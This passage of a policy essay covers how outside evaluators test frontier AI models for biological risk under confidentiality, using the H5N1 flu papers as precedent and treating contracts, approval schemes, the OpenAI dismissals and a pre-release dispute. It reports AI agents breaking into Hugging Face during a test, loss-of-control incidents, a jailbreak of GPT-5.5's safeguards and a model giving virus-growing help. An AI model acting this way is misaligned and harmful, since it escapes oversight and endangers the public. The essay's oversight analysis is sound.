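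The US government had funded the work, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had advised against a national reliability program in 2009, reviewed both papers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members received the manuscripts by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. The rest of the board soon joined the review, which lasted five and a half weeks. In December the board recommended publishing the general finding without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

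Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September, so the idea was public before the review began. The argument over the papers then publicized it far more. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy often have this effect, because they reveal to attackers which approaches experts fear most.

The board wanted the full details shared privately with responsible scientists who needed them. Someone monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations, for example, would have to know which mutations to look for. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that they could not set up such a system quickly. US and Dutch export rules were one obstacle. Export law generally doesn't cover published information, so removing the details from the papers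 made those details harder to share lawfully with the specialists who needed them.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some changes. The majority now thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the data could help with surveillance. It also feared that international cooperation on flu would suffer if the United States redacted the papers. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone misuse the research in the near term. They doubted health officials could make much use of the mutations soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance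 was too slow.

The meeting was only partly a fresh look at the science. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. He also wrote that Fouchier had told the board of a further mutation, not in the paper, that made the virus easier to adapt. The board may have been referring to this finding when it advised against publishing additional information that would allow someone to build a lethal airborne virus. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright described the reversal as a practical decision. The board seems to have reversed itself both because the researchers' clarifications made the papers look less dangerous and because it had no workable alternative to full publication.

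The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence later that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement, arguing that export law exempts basic scientific research. A Dutch court rejected the challenge in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case left open whether a scientist needs a government's permission to publish such work.

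An evaluator can avoid some of these mistakes because it knows before a test that the results may be dangerous. It can choose reviewers, apply for licences and agree on redactions in advance, whereas the board had to do everything after the experiments were over. Evaluators also have an advantage that the flu researchers lacked, because a model, unlike a virus, can often be fixed by its developer.

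### Does secrecy protect the public or the developer?

Critics argue that withholding evaluation details is too convenient for developers. Epoch AI suggests that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because evidence of danger brings delays and restrictions. It accepts that some secrecy protects the public but doubts that this fully explains the omissions. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people with only the internet scored 25%, and it set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. That would be 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic did not give the scale's range, though publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

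Companies in other industries have hidden dangers by controlling the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. An AI developer can claim, sometimes truthfully, that disclosure would endanger the public, which neither Merck nor Volkswagen needed to do. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

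Secrecy can also keep honest mistakes from being corrected. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and their journal agreed because no treatment was known. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked, so the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. An evaluator with a faulty answer key could similarly overstate or understate a risk. Precautions can easily prevent anyone from repeating a test, as when the Law Reform Institute hid which weapons categories it had tested.

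Much of the information missing from evaluation reports is not hazardous. Developers could publish the number of questions, the range of possible scores, the human comparison and the version of the test without helping an attacker, and neither the Forum's tiers nor STREAM gives them a good reason to withhold these details. If a developer omits them, readers should suspect haste, embarrassment or commercial caution before assuming that publication would endanger the public.

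The botulinum case offers some support for reviewing the hazardous remainder confidentially. The correction came after other specialists received the material and did not require giving the material to everyone. But the correction took about two years, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. A reviewer of a biological evaluation would need the questions, answers and transcripts while the test was still under way, and the freedom to say publicly that the conclusion was wrong.

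## Contracts and approval schemes that bind evaluators

The agreement an evaluator and a developer sign before a test mostly determines whether the evaluator may contradict the developer in public. It also sets what the evaluator's staff may see, which computers they use and what happens if something leaks. Evaluators have much less power than developers in negotiating it and no uniform rules to rely on, according to NPR. Official approval schemes could settle some of these questions, but existing and proposed schemes mostly concern expertise and funding rather than secrecy.

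### The developer's security terms

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms such an agreement could contain, mainly for evaluators who work inside a developer's office and examine how it uses AI internally. Most biological evaluators instead test a model remotely before its release. For remote tests of dangerous capabilities, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests lighter terms, including non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

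Evaluators who work on site may have to use only managed devices, which are computers the developer owns and controls. American courts use a similar method in patent cases, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and may not copy it. OpenAI used managed devices in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their devices "never left the premises".

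Least-privilege access limits each account to the systems the test requires. Someone checking a biological filter would need the model and the filter's settings, but not the code used to train the model. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators OpenAI chose in November, aims to apply the same principle to its own staff. An engineer there might see only the label "model 1", so fewer people know whose model Apollo is testing.

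A developer can also vet each evaluator before granting access and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. US law similarly bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong restrictions might leak fewer trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Escorts and separate rooms can keep visitors from overhearing conversations unrelated to the test.

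Logs record what evaluators do on the developer's systems, and software can flag unusual activity, such as a mass download. An incident plan specifies whom the evaluator must notify and who investigates. Revocation terms let the developer disable accounts quickly. Speed matters especially with remote testers, because stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation's systems, and a leaked key can keep working for months.

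The agreement may also ban copies outside the building, set dates for deleting files, or have a neutral third party hold the evaluator's notes. If material leaks anyway, the developer can end the evaluator's access and sue for breach of contract. A small nonprofit could probably not pay large damages, and no payment would make a published answer about a virus secret again, so the developer relies mainly on the terms that prevent leaks.

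An evaluator of biological risk also has secrets to protect from the developer. A one-way non-disclosure agreement covers only the developer's information, so the evaluator needs a matching promise from the developer about its test questions and answers. The evaluator should also keep its answer key off any laptop the developer manages, because the developer may be able to read anything stored there.

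### What the evaluator needs in return

The evaluator first needs a right of access to the systems, staff and documents relevant to its question. Nobody can list all of these in advance, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant later requests by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. The need for this became clear after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour on site, separately from the pilot, but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

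Agreements differ widely in what they let the evaluator publish. Some keep the test itself secret, while others allow a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions and a note on whether each redaction affects the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication after seeing the findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but the developer would have most reason to use it when the findings were most alarming.

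Recent agreements fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend:

| Assessment | Who controlled the conclusions | What the developer could withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers' internal AI use, February to March 2026 | METR | Non-public information that the developer did not approve for release |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood, in a broad summary | The full 61-page report, plus sensitive details in the summary |
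| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that an evaluator can have editorial control while much remains secret. METR did not need the developers' approval for the report, but they decided which non-public facts it could include. A developer with that power cannot rewrite a conclusion but can make it look poorly supported. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. Apollo has better terms in this respect because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

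An evaluator also needs someone to warn if the developer ignores it. Charnock and colleagues describe an escalation path that starts with a senior employee responsible for safety and continues to the board or another oversight body. They would add a government agency later, for exceptional cases. METR ran its first embedded test at Anthropic in March 2026, and its public report described no formal escalation path. Anthropic fixed one software bug within 24 hours, so METR did not need to escalate it, but that quick response is a poor guide to how a company would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

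Whistleblowing rights belong to individuals rather than organisations. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to preserve these rights by allowing exceptions to confidentiality and protecting individuals from retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's own managers. US trade secret law already protects people from trade secret claims if they confidentially tell a government official about a secret solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a model's ability to help with a virus is not in itself a violation, so a tester with an urgent warning might not be protected.

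Evaluators need protection from lawsuits because their work often involves things that a developer's ordinary terms of use forbid, such as defeating a filter. A contractual safe harbour is the developer's promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. It binds only the developer, so another company could still sue if a test damaged its systems, and a prosecutor could still bring an export-control case. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an export safe harbour to address the risk of prosecution.

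A court may force an evaluator to hand over its records. Charnock and colleagues mention a federal court's order that the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. AI evaluators could soon face similar demands. ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. An agreement can require the evaluator to notify the developer of a demand for records and to ask the court for a protective order. If the records include biological transcripts, such an order would protect the public as well as the developer's secrets.

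### How security terms can weaken independence

Most security terms give the developer some power over the people evaluating it. Charnock and colleagues warn that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith. For example, an escort hired to protect trade secrets may also make employees reluctant to talk to evaluators.

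| Security term | How it can weaken the evaluation | A fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Managed devices | The developer can read notes and early drafts | A neutral custodian holds the notes |
| Least-privilege access | The developer decides what is relevant | Access by default, with reasons for refusals |
| Vetting | The developer can reject a known critic | Rejection only on stated security grounds |
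| Escorts | Employees speak less freely | Some private interviews |
| Logging | The developer sees which fault the evaluator is pursuing | Only a separate security team reads the logs |
| Revocation | The developer can stop an awkward test | Written reasons, which the evaluator may publish |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how rules about contact with employees can limit an investigation. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing", but an evaluator cannot easily suggest those employees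 before it learns what they know.

OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. According to Apollo's explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes, either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. This helps keep employees' mistakes and unrelated secrets out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to keep out accurate remarks that embarrass it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

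An evaluator has more to fear from losing access if it also depends on the developer for income. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC (2026), so it had less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but it still needed OpenAI's permission for access.

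### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 showed that the rules on evaluators' access also affect a developer's own staff. On 1 October, the company announced that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on safety, and the other two worked on alignment, which means making models act as people intend.

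The Journal reported that the alleged mishandling included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays that reporting, says the accounts identify neither the material nor the organisation. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Journal did not connect the dismissals to that work.

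Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote on 8 October that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that this would let OpenAI cut corners on safety. All three also published an open letter to OpenAI's board and several of its oversight and advisory bodies, calling on the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

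OpenAI rejected their account the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. They denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, and said they forgave good-faith mistakes and encouraged internal criticism. They also promised to provide details in the coming weeks about contracts with outside assessors.

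The public evidence does not show who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee could break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, whether the evaluator already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private, so it may never publish this information.

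Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The contracts OpenAI announced on 16 November clarify the permitted channels, at least for Apollo, by naming the employees it may speak to. This protects those employees, who can show that they had permission, more than it protects an unlisted colleague who has noticed a problem. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers considered the new conditions unacceptable.

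An agreement could reduce the risk to employees by stating which material evaluators are entitled to see and protecting employees from punishment for sharing it in good faith. An employee who was unsure could ask a named lawyer first. The developer could still punish a real leak, such as giving an evaluator the weights of an unrelated model.

### What outside approval requires

If a trustworthy body approved evaluators, developers would have less reason to impose their own vetting and security rules. The European Union has the most developed scheme. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code generally requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to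 be safe, and for developers that search for an evaluator but cannot find one.

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs relevant expertise, appropriate information security and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it receives. The developer chooses the evaluator and judges whether it meets these conditions. The evaluator is entitled to "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not define this, and that it could range from asking a model questions to seeing its internal workings and retraining it. A developer could therefore comply with the Code while imposing strict security terms and giving fairly limited access.

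The Code gives better protection to independent researchers who study models already on the market. Signatories promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow rules such as respecting user data and not endangering public safety. A signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, although it can ask for longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk. Signatories also agree not to train on the researchers' test material without permission, which helps evaluators who keep their question sets private. These commitments do not clearly cover someone testing an unreleased model under contract.

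In the United States, the "trusted partners" that get early access to models under Executive Order 14409 are mainly critical infrastructure firms, and becoming a trusted partner would not make an organisation an evaluator. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing these partners. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to consult the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and to write criteria based on what a partner does. Without published criteria, an evaluator cannot tell whether its security would be good enough or whether biological testing would count as a reason for access.

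The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a developer could not easily punish a critical report by hiring someone else next time. The four main recommendations cover government oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of auditors. Security is not a separate recommendation, but the accreditation standards could include it, perhaps by borrowing from NIST SP 800-171.

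California and Illinois have moved beyond proposals. CNBC reports that California's governor signed two laws in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. In the model that the nonprofit Fathom has promoted, government licenses such organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law.

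| Scheme | Who vets the evaluator | Who inspects its security | After a leak | Legal protection from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The developer | The contract and ordinary law apply | A promise not to retaliate, for research on released models |
| Trusted partners | Federal agencies, working with industry | Unclear without published criteria | Loss of early access seems likely | None apparent |
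| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Probably the clearinghouse | It could presumably withdraw accreditation | Not among the main recommendations |
| California | The state, if it follows the licensing model | Depends on the state's detailed rules | Removal from the registry is a plausible penalty | A registry entry alone would give little |
| Illinois | The developer that hires the auditor | Probably the developer | The contract and ordinary law apply | None from the duty to commission an audit |

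None of these schemes seems likely to replace the developer's own security checks soon. The EU and Illinois leave the choice of evaluator to the developer, and an auditor who checks a company's paperwork once a year needs different precautions from one who tests whether an unfiltered model can help someone work with viruses. A clearinghouse that inspected evaluators' security could spare them from answering the same questions for every developer. It would also hold details of the weaknesses of every evaluator it inspected, so it would need strong security itself.

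### A dispute just before release

Suppose the Boston evaluator is testing an unreleased model remotely. Its agreement has a broad confidentiality clause, lets it publish after the developer reviews the draft, and has no provision for reporting findings to the government. Three days before the release, with every safeguard on, the model gives one tester a workable solution to a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The evaluator considers this a serious danger. The developer replies that a trained virologist could work out the solution anyway and refuses to delay the release.

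The evaluator can report the finding to its contact at the developer, and should do so in writing. It can also ask to speak to the senior employee responsible for safety. Some developers have a body above management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this agreement gives the evaluator no right to address it. The evaluator can discuss the finding with colleagues who need to know, as long as export rules allow. Asking a virologist at another evaluator to settle a disagreement about the finding would probably breach the confidentiality clause.

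A government institute would be the most useful outsider to consult. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the American and British institutes have tested the company's models, including their safeguards against biological misuse. If a developer has such an agreement, the evaluator can ask the developer to send the finding to an institute for a second opinion. The evaluator would risk a lawsuit if it sent the finding itself without the developer's consent.

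California may offer a way around this, because a separate law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If this developer's framework rules out releasing a model with such an ability, a tester could reasonably suspect a violation and report it confidentially to the state's attorney general. Trade secret law would then protect the tester, though the developer might still argue that the report breached the contract. The tester's position would be much weaker if the framework left the release decision to the developer's judgment. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain employees of developers, but not an outside evaluator's staff.

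Publishing would not help in time. The evaluator should not publish the solution under any circumstances, and the developer's review of even a one-line warning could easily take more than three days. The evaluator could publish its overall conclusion after the release, if the agreement lets it do so over the developer's objections, but users would already have the model by then.

Something similar happened in April 2026 with the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim complained that developers have no obligation to listen to such testers. OpenAI did respond to SecureBio's finding about DNA orders in October by supplying a safer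 version, so outside warnings can work without a legal duty, but in both cases OpenAI made the final decision.

The approval schemes would change the Boston evaluator's options as follows:

- **EU Code:** The developer must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, including outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. Officials might therefore learn of the disagreement, but probably not before the release. European whistleblower law can also protect a contractor's staff who report a breach of the AI Act.
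- **Trusted partners:** The evaluator would gain no clear right to warn anyone. The order's classified tests cover cyber abilities, so officials might not be looking for a biological finding either.
- **Clearinghouse:** The evaluator could presumably report to the body that assigned it, which would be in a good position to appoint a second expert. The proposal would need to state this explicitly, along with who could see the hazardous details.
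- **California:** A licensed organisation might have a duty to report to the state, depending on the detailed rules. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but an ability that nobody has misused would probably not count as an incident.
- **Illinois:** The annual audit could reveal that the developer broke its framework, perhaps months after the release. It would do little to resolve a scientific disagreement in three days.

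The evaluator could have avoided most of this uncertainty by negotiating another clause before the test. The clause might let it send a short, confidential account of any severe unresolved finding to a named government institute, with a copy to the developer, 24 hours after raising it internally. That would fit the Frontier Model Forum's advice to limit such details to people who can reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues caution that developers may be less willing to take part if evaluators can go to the government. But by proposing the clause before the test, an evaluator can find out whether the developer will accept it while neither side knows what the evaluator will find.
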